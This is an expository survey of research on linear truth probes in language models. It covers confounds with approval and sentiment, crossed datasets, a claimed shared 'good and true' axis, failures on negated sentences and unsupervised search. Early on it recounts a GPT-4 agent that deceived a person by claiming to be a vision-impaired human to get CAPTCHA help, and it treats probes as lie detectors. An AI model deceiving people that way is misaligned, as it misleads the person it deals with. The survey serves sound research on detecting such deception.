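# Separating truth from approval and sentiment when probing language models

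## What a truth probe reads and how approval gets mixed in

A truth probe is a small classifier that predicts whether a statement is true, using only a language model's internal state as the model processes the statement. Researchers want truth probes because a model's output is a poor guide to the information inside it. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) recall an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4 that needed a person's help to get past a CAPTCHA. The agent wrote in its scratchpad that it should not reveal it was a robot, then told the person it was a human with impaired vision. A working truth probe would flag that falsehood without anyone having to read the scratchpad.

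Truth probes often score well, but people dispute what the score means. In most collections of true and false statements, the true ones are also those people accept, expect and are comfortable hearing. A probe could separate the two groups by detecting any of these properties instead of truth. So a high score doesn't show whether the model has anything like a belief about the world or only a record of what people tend to endorse.

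### From activations to a score

A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and passes each token through a stack of layers. At every layer, a token has an activation, a vector of numbers that the next layer transforms. Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model from Meta, has 32 layers, and each activation has 4,096 numbers. Information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so researchers usually take the activation at the last token of the statement, often the full stop, because that activation can include information from everything before it.

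A linear probe reduces that vector to one number. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, subtract the average training activation from an item's activation to get a vector h, and then compute

p(true) = σ(w · h), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The dot product w · h measures how far the item lies along the truth direction w, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The choice of w determines what the probe measures.

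Logistic regression picks the w that makes the correct labels as probable as possible. With y = 1 for true and y = 0 for false, it maximises the sum of y log σ(w · h) + (1 − y) log(1 − σ(w · h)) over the training statements. Difference of means needs no optimisation. It subtracts the average activation of the false statements from that of the true ones, so w = μ₊ − μ₋. Marks and Tegmark prefer difference of means. If another feature varies independently of truth but its direction is not quite at right angles to the truth direction, logistic regression tilts w to cancel the interference, whereas difference of means averages the feature away. They also found that changing activations along the difference-of-means direction had more effect on the model's answers. Logistic regression is more accurate, at least in the comparison that *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) reports. Neither method does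 much to separate truth from a feature that rises and falls with it, which is the case that matters for approval.

Researchers often grade a probe by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random true item above a random false one. A perfect probe scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. A probe that scores 0 still separates true items from false ones, but ranks every pair backwards. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on versions containing "not". In layers 4 to 10, the probes were nearly perfect on the plain sentences but had an AUROC close to 0 on the negated ones, so the activations separated the negated sentences cleanly, but along something other than truth.

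That failure would not show up in the usual check, which is training on most of a dataset (typically 80%) and testing on the rest. The held-out items come from the same source as the training items and share their quirks. An out-of-distribution test uses items of a different kind. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained probes on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. On held-out TruthfulQA items, logistic regression classified 82.3% correctly and difference of means 77.1%. Averaged over eight other datasets, accuracy fell to 54.4% and 50.7%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Training on more than 40 datasets at once raised accuracy on unfamiliar tasks to about 70%, so some of what the probes read generalizes.

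Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, compare the problem to an image classifier that learns cows from photographs of cows on grass and camels from photographs of camels on sand. The classifier may then label a cow on a beach as a camel. They think the problem is worse for truth, because probes are trained on human labels, and people can give uncontroversial labels only to uncontroversial statements. Statements such as "France is hexagonal" and "We are morally responsible for our choices" therefore have to be left out of the training set. In the statements that remain, truth coincides with nearly every other property a probe might detect. Human labels may also fail to reflect what the model has stored. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, give the example "The city of Bissau is in Congo", which is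 false, but a given model may hold no information about it either way. They add that a probe's score of 0.5 could reflect the model's uncertainty or merely a weak probe.

### Properties that travel with truth

A statement is true if it matches the facts. Someone endorses a statement if they accept it, whether or not it is true. Many people, for example, endorse the false claim that humans use only a tenth of their brains. Agreement is narrower and means that the statement matches what the particular person in the conversation already thinks. Approval is a favourable evaluation of what a statement says or of the person saying it. Someone can endorse a statement without approving of what it says, as when they accept a fact but deplore it.

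Sentiment, or valence, is how positive or negative the content or wording is. "Smoking causes lung cancer" has negative content, but it is true, widely endorsed and socially acceptable to say. Measured sentiment also differs from stance, which is being for or against something. In *What is Sentiment Meant to Mean to Language Models?* (2024), models' answers to a prompt about sentiment differed more from their answers about stance than from their answers about emotional valence.

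Likelihood is the probability that the model assigns to the text. Marks and Tegmark measured its correlation with truth in LLaMA-2-70B, an older Meta model. The correlation was 0.85 for sentences that place a city in a country and 0.95 for Spanish-to-English translations. Inserting "not" changed the correlations to −0.63 and −0.89. For example, after "The city of Paris is not in", the model still gives France the highest probability of any country.

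Levinstein and Herrmann list other properties that a probe might detect instead of truth, including "true and commonly believed" and "true and socially acceptable to assert". Mixed properties like these are especially hard to distinguish from truth. For example, if every true sentence in the data is also socially acceptable to assert, the second property fits the labels exactly as well as truth does.

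The remedy is a crossed design, a dataset with all four combinations of truth and the rival property. For truth and approval, two combinations are easy to find examples for. "Regular exercise is good for the heart" is true and approved, and "Washing your hands spreads disease" is false and disapproved. The other two are harder. "Selling cigarettes has made some people very rich" is true, but few people would approve of what it describes. "Hard work is always rewarded" is false, but people endorse it and like hearing it. Only the mismatched statements can show whether the probe tracks truth or approval.

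### A worked example

A small calculation shows how badly the confound can mislead while everything looks fine. Let t be +1 for a true item and −1 for a false one, and let s be +1 for an approved item and −1 for a disapproved one. Both values of each are equally common, and the correlation between t and s is 0.9. It follows that t and s match on 95% of items and differ on 5%. Suppose the model stores the two properties along perpendicular directions of unit length, u for truth and v for approval, with approval k times as strong. Leaving out everything else, an item's activation is

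x = t u + k s v.

Among true items the average of s is 0.9, so their average activation is u + 0.9k v. For false items it is −u − 0.9k v. Subtracting and halving gives the probe direction w = u + 0.9k v, and the probe scores an item

w · x = t + 0.9k² s.

Increasing the strength k affects the score in two ways, since it both lengthens the approval part of the probe direction and moves each item further out along the approval axis. At k = 2 the score is t + 3.6s, and a cut-off at zero gives the following results for the four cells.

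| Cell | Share of ordinary items | Score | Probe's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, approved | 47.5% | 4.6 | true (correct) |
| True, disapproved | 2.5% | −2.6 | false (wrong) |
| False, approved | 2.5% | 2.6 | true (wrong) |
| False, disapproved | 47.5% | −4.6 | false (correct) |

The score always has the same sign as s, so the probe detects approval. On held-out items from the same source, it has 95% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.9975. On the mismatched items alone, both accuracy and AUROC are zero. Pooling the cells can hide this failure even in a well-designed test. With four cells of equal size, accuracy drops to 50% but AUROC is still 0.75, which many readers would take for a mediocre truth probe. Results should therefore be reported separately for each cell.

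This happens even when approval is only slightly stronger than truth. The probe misclassifies the mismatched cells when 0.9k² exceeds 1, or when k is above about 1.05.

Training the same probe on equal numbers from all four cells removes the approval part of w, because s then averages zero among both true and false items. The score is then just t, however large k is. Partial balancing leaves some correlation r between truth and approval, and the score becomes t + rk² s. At k = 2, the errors persist until r falls below 0.25, which requires mismatched items to make up more than 37.5% of the data. Another option is to erase approval from the activations first, but an eraser fitted to such unbalanced data also removes part of the truth signal.

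Without noise, logistic regression does better here, because the truth axis alone separates the two classes and a few mismatched items are enough to reveal it. But real activations are noisy. Marks and Tegmark describe a corrected difference of means that discounts directions in which items of the same class vary a lot. In this example, where the truth signal has size 1, the corrected version classifies the mismatched cells correctly only while the noise along each axis has a standard deviation below about 0.54. If the training data contain no mismatched items, no fitting method can help, because training on either label is then the same optimisation, as Jayabahu (2026) points out in *The Truth Was Never Gone*.

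The perpendicular axes are an assumption, and the evidence for it is mixed. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports that a direction separating what people of a past era believed from what they thought false is nearly perpendicular to the truth direction. *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* (2025) argues instead that "good" and "true" share one dimension. If an activation held only the sum t + ks along a single axis, no choice of w would let a linear probe separate the two terms, even with balanced data.

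Published probes behave like the one in the table. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) built test sets in which truth conflicts with a suspected confound. In one, the confound is obedience to instructions. The prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the choice is between "(13)", which is right but disobeys, and "[11]", which is wrong but obeys. On Llama 3.3 70B, the earlier probes had AUROCs between 0.03 and 0.39, apart from one that the researchers describe as inverted throughout. They then trained a probe on data that included questions with an instruction to answer incorrectly, so that obedience conflicted with truth, and its AUROC was 1.000. The researchers acknowledge that they designed the training data around this confound, so the result shows that the remedy works for confounds someone has thought of.

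### Why moral sentences leave the cells empty

To label "Selling cigarettes has made some people very rich" for both truth and approval, a researcher needs two independent sources: company accounts for truth and a survey of attitudes for approval. For "It is wrong to break a promise to a friend", a survey can supply the approval label, but there are no records like company accounts to supply the truth label. Datasets of moral sentences take their truth labels from people's verdicts, so those labels already reflect approval.

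LaCroix and Luccioni (2022), in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, argue that nobody can build a benchmark of moral correctness, because doing so assumes that ethics is objective, which philosophers dispute. They would prefer researchers to talk about values and state whose values they mean. Moral claims are difficult for probing even if ethics is objective. A moral realist, who thinks some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks, can say that "Slavery is permissible" was false even where most people accepted it, and label it false but endorsed. But that label depends on the judgement of the researcher and the annotators, so a probe that matches it could be tracking present-day approval.

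The labels in use are unreliable even as records of judgement. ETHICS, a widely used dataset of short moral scenarios, took its labels from crowdworkers. When academic philosophers relabelled a sample for *Is ETHICS about ethics?* (2024), they disagreed with 19% of the labels on the utilitarianism pairs. Those labels record which of two scenarios is more pleasant, so they are close to sentiment labels. Two people can also reach the same verdict for different reasons, so *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) has annotators choose among ten moral principles, such as harm, fairness or gratitude, to explain why an action is wrong, and treats a match on the final label as only part of the evidence.

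Researchers can vary moral verdicts independently of sentiment. Good deeds tend to be pleasant to read about and bad ones unpleasant, but *Value Entanglement* (2026) weakened that link by attaching cheerful clauses to immoral scenarios and gloomy clauses to moral ones. This design can show that a model's moral signal reflects more than sentiment, but it can't distinguish moral truth from moral approval, because both would give the same answers.

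### Four standards for something like belief

Even if a probe gets all four cells right on factual statements, that would not by itself show that the model believes anything. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use as requirements for calling an internal representation belief-like. All four come in degrees, and the paper leaves open whether any current model meets them.

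**Accuracy** means that the representation is mostly right about things the model ought to get right. If beliefs are to explain why models perform so well, they should be largely true. Held-out testing is a weak check because, as Herrmann and Levinstein warn, many other properties coincide with truth on well-settled facts, such as being true and believed by most Westerners. Crossed datasets are the stronger check because they also require accuracy in the mismatched cells. Role-play and counterfactual framing test accuracy in a similar way, by having a character or premise support a false statement. Sentiment erasure tests whether accuracy survives the removal of a rival signal.

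**Coherence** covers logical consistency and stability under rewording. A representation that marks "Paris is in France" as true should mark the negation "Paris is not in France" as false and the compound statement "Paris is in France and Proust was French" as true. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt an early probe that had done well on plain statements, and its accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% when they added negations. Later results are better. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), probes trained on simple statements also worked on logical transformations of them, though consistent truth directions appeared only in the more capable models.

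A coherence check does little to separate truth from approval. For any statement x and any property P, the probability that x is true and has P, plus the probability that x is false or lacks P, equals 1. If P is "socially acceptable to assert", then being both true and socially acceptable passes the check just as truth does.

**Uniformity** requires that the same decoding method work across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein's reason is mainly practical. Probes are meant to be used where nobody knows the answer, which would be impossible if every topic needed a different direction. Transfer tests check for uniformity by applying a probe trained on one topic, persona or kind of truth to another. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth worked on the others. They did poorly on sycophantic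 lies and on cases where the prompt had set up an expectation of falsehood, which made true statements surprising.

**Use** means that the model draws on the representation to produce its output, as one draws on a belief. Researchers test this by steering, which means altering the activations and observing the effect. In Herrmann and Levinstein's illustration, a model advises someone going out in the rain to take an umbrella. If pushing its activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity makes it recommend a newspaper instead, the model was relying on that representation. They concede that belief is harder to test than grammar. Changing the stored number of a noun from plural to singular should change the next verb from "are" to "is", but the effect of changing a belief depends on the model's goal. A common shortcut is to steer and see whether the model's answer flips from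 "true" to "false". This test can't distinguish truth from approval, because steering along a direction for endorsement could also flip the answer.

These standards are demanding, but a representation of what human raters accept could largely meet them. It could be coherent, since people who accept a claim usually reject its denial, and it could cover every subject that raters have views on. It would also be useful to the model, because training on human ratings, as Herrmann and Levinstein describe it, makes models better at telling users what they want to hear. Low accuracy in the mismatched cells would count against it, but nobody has the labels to check that for moral sentences.

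## The claim that good and true share one axis

Yi-Long Lu, Jiajun Song and Wei Wang claim in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* that, roughly speaking, models store truth and approval on one axis, which they call the Valence-Assent Axis. If so, no linear probe could separate the two. Valence means "what is good", and assent means the model's agreement with factual claims, or "what is true". Their evidence is very high correlations and strong steering effects. But in almost every task the model has to give a verdict, so the axis could represent that verdict rather than goodness or truth.

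### Finding the axis

Lu, Song and Wang worked mainly with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a mid-sized open model from Alibaba with 48 layers. They collected 175 value statements on 40 topics, such as "Abortion should be a legal option", and asked the model for its opinion of each in two formats. In one, the model answers A to support the statement or B to oppose it. In the other, it gives a number from 0 (complete opposition) to 9 (complete support).

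To extract the axis, they used 134 of the statements, chosen so that the model supported about half and opposed about half. They took the activation at the last token of each prompt, where the model is about to answer, and ran principal component analysis (PCA). PCA uses no labels. It finds the direction v of unit length along which the activations h vary most,

v₁ = the v that maximises Var(v · h),

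then the most variable direction at right angles to that one, and so on. PCA doesn't determine which end of a direction is positive, so the researchers made "support" the positive end.

They did this at every layer for both formats and chose layer 28, where the first components from the two formats were most alike, with a correlation of 0.761. The first component accounted for 26.3% of the variance there, and a statement's position along it had a correlation of 0.892 with the model's choice. No other component had an absolute correlation above 0.3.

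This procedure favours finding a verdict signal. Every prompt requires the model to take a stance, the statements split evenly between the two stances, and the activations come from just before the answer. PCA picks out large differences between prompts, and the model's upcoming answer is probably one of the largest. A more informative question is whether the same axis matters outside value statements.

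### From opinions to words, headlines and facts

For valence, the researchers had the model classify words such as "gain" and "loss" as positive or negative, and took the first component of those activations as a valence axis. The words' positions on this axis and on the original one correlated at 0.964. For truth, they used 100 statements about the order of two letters, such as "'a' comes before 'b' in alphabetical order", and asked the model whether each was right or wrong. The correlation was 0.995 for these statements and 0.988 for 1,000 sums, half of them wrong.

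However, the researchers class a quarter of the word list's valenced pairs as epistemic, including true/false, correct/incorrect and accurate/inaccurate. Some of the overlap between "good" and "true" was therefore already in the stimuli.

Steering gave consistent results. Adding a multiple of the axis to the activations at layer 28 made the model judge news headlines as more positive, with regression coefficients of 0.734 when it answered M or N and 0.839 when it answered on a scale from 0 to 9. When the model had to choose between two words without any context, steering moved it towards the favourable word in pairs like "correct" and "incorrect". Steering had no significant effect on pairs like "banana" and "apple", so it wasn't just disturbing the model's choices.

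The factual questions were 30 yes/no items from TruthfulQA, and the model was asked to write out its reasoning before answering. In a fitted regression, the odds of a correct answer fall by a factor of about 400 between no steering and the strongest steering towards the wrong answer. Questions about the alphabetical order of words gave a similar result, whether the reasoning came before or after the answer.

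Steering also changed the model's written reasoning. Another language model, DeepSeek R1, graded each piece of reasoning for factual correctness and for consistency with the final answer. As steering against the truth grew stronger, sound reasoning gave way mostly to what the researchers call coherent hallucinations, in which false claims support a false answer. For example, one question asked whether more than 20% of Americans have passports. Without steering, the model wrote that about 43% of adults do and answered yes. A weak negative setting changed the verdict but not the stored fact. The model again gave 43%, noted that this was well above 20%, and still answered no. At the strongest negative setting, it wrote that official statistics put the figure below 20% and answered no.

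The model also wrote short arguments about 30 debatable statements. Steering moved both the arguments and their conclusions from opposition towards support. The share of sound arguments was 66.7% at full opposition and 36.7% at full support. The statements probably explain some of that difference, because they include flat-earth theory and astrology, which are easier to argue against than for.

Lu, Song and Wang repeated the main tests in eight instruction-tuned models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. In all eight, steering affected opinions and headline judgments, and pushing against the truth produced more coherent hallucinations. The correlation with the letter-order axis ranged from 0.741 to 0.999, and the correlation with word valence from 0.861 to 0.993. Something in these models clearly generalizes across tasks, but it is less clear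 what it represents.

### Verdict signals and truth signals

Suppose a prompt contains a true statement and the question "Is this true?" The model's activation might record that the statement is true (a truth signal), that the answer is yes (a verdict signal), or only which word comes next. If the question becomes "Is this false?", a truth signal stays the same and a verdict signal reverses.

Lu, Song and Wang's own interpretation partly supports the verdict reading. They suggest that the axis controls whether the model endorses or rejects a proposition, and predict that it would have little influence on a question like "3 + 8 = ?", which calls for no stance. This is a weaker claim than saying that the axis encodes "what is true".

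The prompts in the paper's supplement use different answer wording for different tasks: A or B for opinions, M or N for headlines, "right" or "wrong" for letters and sums, "Yes" or "No" for TruthfulQA, and numbers for the rating scales. An axis that only made the letter A more likely would not change an answer from N to M, so these results rule out an axis that only promotes one particular answer word.

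But none of the listed prompts reverses the meaning of the answers. A always means support, M always means positive, and a high number is always favourable. Also, no prompt asks only whether a statement is wrong or a headline is negative. The positive end of the axis therefore goes with a favourable reply in every task, and the results would look much the same if the axis encoded only whether the reply was favourable.

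One analysis in the supplement compares truth with the model's answers by measuring how well an item's position on the axis predicts each of them on the letter questions. For Gemma-2-9B, which got only 51% of these questions right, the AUROC was 1.000 for the model's own answers and 0.706 for the truth. The other small models show the same pattern less strongly, and the researchers conclude that the axis mainly reflects internal confidence rather than external correctness. The Qwen2.5-14B results do little to separate the two, because the model was right 92% of the time and its two scores barely differ.

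Qwen2.5-72B, the largest model, is an exception. Position predicted the truth at 0.999 but the model's answers at only 0.938, and the model answered just 78% of the questions correctly. A signal that tracked only the model's verdict should predict its answers better than the truth. This result comes from one model on 100 very simple questions, but it is the study's best evidence for a signal closer to truth.

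### Why a correlation of 0.995 does not mean identity

The correlations of 0.964 and 0.995 compare where the stimuli fall along two axes, not the directions of the axes. In the supplement, the original axis has a correlation of 0.556 with the valence vector and 0.640 with the truth vector. Identical directions would have a correlation of 1.

Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, study a measure that explains the gap. For two directions u and v, and data whose covariance matrix is Σ, it is

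r = uᵀΣv / √(uᵀΣu × vᵀΣv).

This quantity is the correlation between positions along u and positions along v. If Σ were the identity matrix, the correlation would equal the cosine of the angle between u and v. But Σ depends on the stimuli, so the same two directions can have a low correlation on one set of statements and a high one on another.

Two well-separated groups push r towards 1. Ying and colleagues use the fact that, for two classes of equal size, Σ is the covariance within the classes plus ¼δδᵀ, where δ is the difference between the class averages. Suppose u and v each separate true statements from false ones by s standard deviations, measured within a class. Suppose also that, within each class, an item's position on u tells us nothing about its position on v. Then

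r = (s²/4) / (1 + s²/4).

The correlation is 0.5 at s = 2, 0.96 at s = 10 and 0.995 at s = 28, even though the correlation within each class is still zero. Separations this wide are not unusual. In every language-model dataset that Ying and colleagues tested, the best direction separated the classes by more than 20 standard deviations. Height and vocabulary are also highly correlated in a sample of fifty toddlers and fifty adults because both differ between the groups, but they are still different properties.

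The letter statements are a sample of this kind. They share one template and differ mainly in their letters, whether they are true, and whether the model calls them right. Adding more statements like these wouldn't help, which is why the 1,000 sums add so little. The stimuli would need to vary more, including true statements that the model rejects and true statements that are unpleasant.

The low vector similarities don't prove that the properties are separate, either. Two directions can differ mostly in dimensions where the activations hardly vary, and those differences hardly affect the probes' outputs. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, the data had fewer than 100 effective dimensions out of 8,192, and the covariance-weighted measure accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred between datasets, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. Testing whether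 the properties are separate requires different stimuli and questions, because no similarity score on the existing ones can settle it.

### A control that could decide the matter

The test uses four statements. "Doctors have wiped out smallpox" is true and pleasant, and "Malaria kills thousands of people every year" is true and unpleasant. Swapping the diseases gives "Doctors have wiped out malaria", which is false and pleasant, and "Smallpox kills thousands of people every year", which is false and unpleasant. The test pairs each statement with four questions, two of them reversed. As before, t is +1 for true and −1 for false, but s is now +1 for pleasant and −1 for unpleasant. The table gives the position on the axis that each hypothesis predicts.

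| What the axis carries | Is it true? | Is it false? | Would it be good? | Would it be bad? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth only | t | t | t | t |
| Valence only | s | s | s | s |
| Truth and valence added together | t + s | t + s | t + s | t + s |
| An assessment on whichever point the prompt raises | t | t | s | s |
| The verdict, yes or no | t | −t | s | −s |

The answer key should also vary, with A meaning yes in half of the prompts and no in the other half. Swapping the key would reverse a direction that tracks the answer letter, but none of the five signals in the table.

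Lu, Song and Wang have data only for the kinds of question in the first and third columns, and they did not vary truth and valence independently. Statements about the alphabet have almost no valence, so t + s is nearly t. The headlines have valence but no truth labels. The last three rows of the table therefore fit their results equally well, and only the third describes good and true sharing one axis.

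Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested reversed questions in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, though without crossing truth and valence. They showed a model a question with a proposed answer and asked either "Is the proposed answer correct?" or "Is the proposed answer incorrect?" They trained a difference-of-means probe on final-layer activations from the first wording and applied it to the second. For Qwen2.5-14B on trivia questions, the probe's AUROC fell from 0.859 to 0.174. The model's own replies scored almost the same on both wordings (0.855 and 0.853), so the probe had mostly learned to detect "yes" rather than whether the proposed answer was correct. Averaged over four models, the AUROC also fell from 0.903 to 0.480 when the question changed from whether a response was safe to whether it was unsafe.

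Jang and colleagues then repaired the probes by comparing activations for the same item under different instructions, finding the few directions along which these differed, and removing those directions from the probe. This raised the two reversed-question scores to 0.829 and 0.891. To repair the safety probe, they used reversed pairs from questions about correctness. Factual and evaluative questions therefore share some of the activity involved in expressing an answer, and PCA on verdict prompts could easily pick up that shared activity.

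The depth of the layer complicates this explanation. Halfway through the models, reversing the question barely lowered the average AUROC of the researchers' probes (from 0.786 to 0.783). The drop was moderate at three quarters of the depth and large by the end. Layer 28 of 48 lies between the halfway and three-quarter points. When the researchers swapped the letters A and B, steering at three quarters of the depth still favoured the reply that meant "correct", though less strongly. So the Valence-Assent Axis may be more than a plain yes, and the fourth row of the table is a serious candidate. However, these results are averages over several models and datasets, and they come from labelled probes, not PCA. To find out, someone would have to test the axis itself with reversed questions.

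The axis a probe finds also depends on whether the prompt asks a question. For simple facts, Poulis and colleagues found that a probe trained on bare statements was almost at right angles to one trained on the same statements preceded by "Is the following correct?" Probes trained under different instructions were closely aligned with one another. An axis found only in prompts that ask for a verdict may therefore differ from whatever separates true and false statements when the model just reads them.

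In a later paper, *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026), the first author of the axis study, had four models answer questions about mathematics and films. Lu recorded the activation at the end of each answer, before requesting any verdict, then used a separate prompt to ask whether the model believed its answer was correct. Lu trained difference-of-means probes on correctness labels in one subject and tested them in the other, on right answers that the model had confidently rejected and wrong answers that it had confidently endorsed. In all eight comparisons, including both for Qwen2.5-14B, the probes tended to rank the endorsed wrong answers above the rejected right ones, with AUROCs from 0.567 to 0.874.

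A signal that follows the model's judgment is thus present before anyone asks for a verdict, so the answer word alone can't explain it. Lu notes that the signal could reflect endorsement or commitment as well as correctness monitoring. It could also be a belief, because beliefs follow the believer's judgment even when that judgment is wrong. In the conflict cases, the model is confidently mistaken about its answer, so even a perfect record of its beliefs would include the wrong answers. Separating belief from endorsement requires cases where the model accepts a statement despite having the information to reject it.

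## Negated statements

Inserting "not" into a sentence is the simplest way to reverse its truth while keeping its topic and nearly all its words. "Paris is in France" becomes the false "Paris is not in France", and the false "Paris is in Australia" becomes the true "Paris is not in Australia". The words "France", "Australia" and "not" each occur in one true and one false sentence, so a probe can't pick out the true sentences by detecting any single word.

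The same applies to every property that negation doesn't change, such as topic. As before, t is +1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one. Let z be +1 if the sentence has the property and −1 if it doesn't. Negating the sentence changes t to −t but keeps z the same, so the products tz and −tz cancel. Once every sentence is paired with its negation, the correlation between truth and the property is zero, however high it was before.

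Negation affects sentiment less predictably than it affects truth. "Stealing is wrong" and "Stealing is not wrong" both contain the negative word "wrong", so a detector of negative words would score them almost alike. Negation often does reverse how pleasant a claim is, but the direction depends on the topic. "Smoking does not cause lung cancer" is false and more comforting than the truth, while "Exercise is not good for the heart" is false and less comforting. A dataset that mixes both kinds can remove the correlation between truth and sentiment. Endorsement is harder to separate from truth, because nearly everyone who accepts "Stealing is wrong" rejects its denial.

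### Probes that got negations backwards

Levinstein and Herrmann found that truth probes failed on negations. They used LLaMA 30B, an early Meta model, and small neural-network probes based on Azaria and Mitchell's design. They trained the probes on affirmative statements about animals, cities, companies and other topics, and tested them on negated scientific facts. Accuracy at the three layers they tried was between 37% and 41%, worse than guessing.

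Levinstein and Herrmann then added the affirmative version of every scientific fact in the test set to the training data, along with 550 labelled negations about companies. The probes' accuracy on the negated facts rose only to between 53% and 60%.

### A general direction and one that depends on polarity

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) proposed an explanation in which true and false statements separate along two directions. The general direction separates them in the same way whether or not the sentence contains a negation. Along the polarity-dependent direction, their order reverses when the sentence is negated. Poulis and colleagues have since tested this explanation, as has Vicidomini (2026) in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*.

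Finding the two directions takes four averages: the mean activations of affirmative true (AT), affirmative false (AF), negated true (NT) and negated false (NF) statements. From these come a truth direction for each polarity,

t_A = AT − AF and t_N = NT − NF,

and then the general direction t_G and the polarity-dependent direction t_P,

t_G ∝ t_A + t_N and t_P ∝ t_A − t_N.

The sign ∝ means that only the direction matters. Adding t_A and t_N keeps what they share, and subtracting one from the other keeps what differs.

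Suppose activations have only two coordinates, with the values in the table. Then t_A = (2, 4) and t_N = (2, −4). Their sum is (4, 0), so t_G lies along the first coordinate, and their difference is (0, 8), so t_P lies along the second. A probe trained only on affirmative sentences uses the direction (1, 2), and a probe trained on both affirmative and negated sentences can use (1, 0).

| Statement | Activation | Affirmative probe | General probe |
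|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| Paris is in Australia (false) | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Australia (true) | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 |

The affirmative probe classifies both plain sentences correctly by a wide margin, but it misclassifies both negated ones because the second coordinate is larger than the first. If the 2s in the table were 0.5s, the probe direction would be (1, 0.5), and "Paris is not in Australia" would score 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 and be classified correctly.

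Despite its name, the polarity-dependent direction doesn't record whether a sentence contains "not". A probe trained only on affirmative sentences could never learn to detect "not", because none of its training sentences contain it. In the table, the second coordinate is 2 for both sentences that pair Paris with France and −2 for both that pair Paris with Australia. This pattern would appear if the direction tracked whether the city and the country belong together, or if it tracked the likelihood of the text and the model largely ignored "not".

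Results from different layers fit that reading. Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variation in Llama-3.1-8B each direction accounts for. At layer 7, t_P accounts for about 38% and t_G for about 10%, close to the four-to-one ratio in the table. Layer 7 is also among the layers where their affirmative probes ranked negated sentences almost perfectly backwards. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues studied, the two directions account for about 33% each. By layer 16, t_G accounts for more than t_P, whose share is falling, and in these middle layers the affirmative probes work on negated sentences. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a stage of the model's processing, not a fixed feature of how it stores truth. Perhaps the early layers encode which words go together and later layers encode what the whole sentence claims. Whatever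 the reason, a probe that fails on negation at one layer may work a few layers later.

Vicidomini found the same reversal in a very small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, using four versions of each fact. At layer 14, an affirmative probe had an AUROC of 0.981 on unseen affirmative facts and 0.079 on negated ones. The general direction scored 0.954 on the negated facts. The cosine between t_A and t_N was −0.415. If these vectors are about equally long, the polarity-dependent part of the signal is about 1.6 times as large as the general part, which is enough to cause the reversal.

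Vicidomini also ran a test without labels. It used pairs of sentences that differ in truth, some pairs affirmative and some negated, and subtracted one activation from the other within each pair. Singular value decomposition, a close relative of PCA, then found the direction along which these differences were largest. It doesn't matter which sentence of a pair is true, because swapping them only changes the sign of the difference. The leading direction had a cosine of 0.959 with t_P and only 0.157 with t_G, so the largest difference between true and false sentences lay along a direction that gives the wrong answer for half of them.

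Negating a sentence with "not" also adds a token and shifts the tokens after it, as Vicidomini points out, so a sentence and its negation match less closely than two sentences that differ by one content word. For experiments that don't concern polarity, Vicidomini therefore makes false sentences by replacing a word, for example changing "The Sun is a star" to "The Sun is a planet". This keeps polarity fixed but loses the balance of vocabulary that negation provides.

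### Searching for truth without labels

A true statement must have a false negation, and that requirement alone may be enough to locate truth in a model's activations. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduces contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method based on this idea. CCS needs no truth labels, so it might one day help people check models on questions they can't answer themselves.

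CCS starts with yes/no questions such as "Are cats mammals?" and makes two versions of each, one ending in "Yes" and one in "No". It records the activation for each version. It then subtracts the average "Yes" activation from all the "Yes" versions and the average "No" activation from all the "No" versions, so that the probe can't simply detect the last word. A linear probe turns the two activations into probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ that the respective versions are true. Training adjusts the probe to minimise the average over all questions of

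[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by always outputting 0.5, so the second term, the confidence loss, penalises the probe unless one of the probabilities is close to 0. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 have a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 have a loss of 0.25. To answer a question, CCS averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ and checks whether the result is above 0.5. The loss doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true", so Burns and colleagues scored both possibilities and kept the more accurate one, which makes 50% the lowest possible accuracy.

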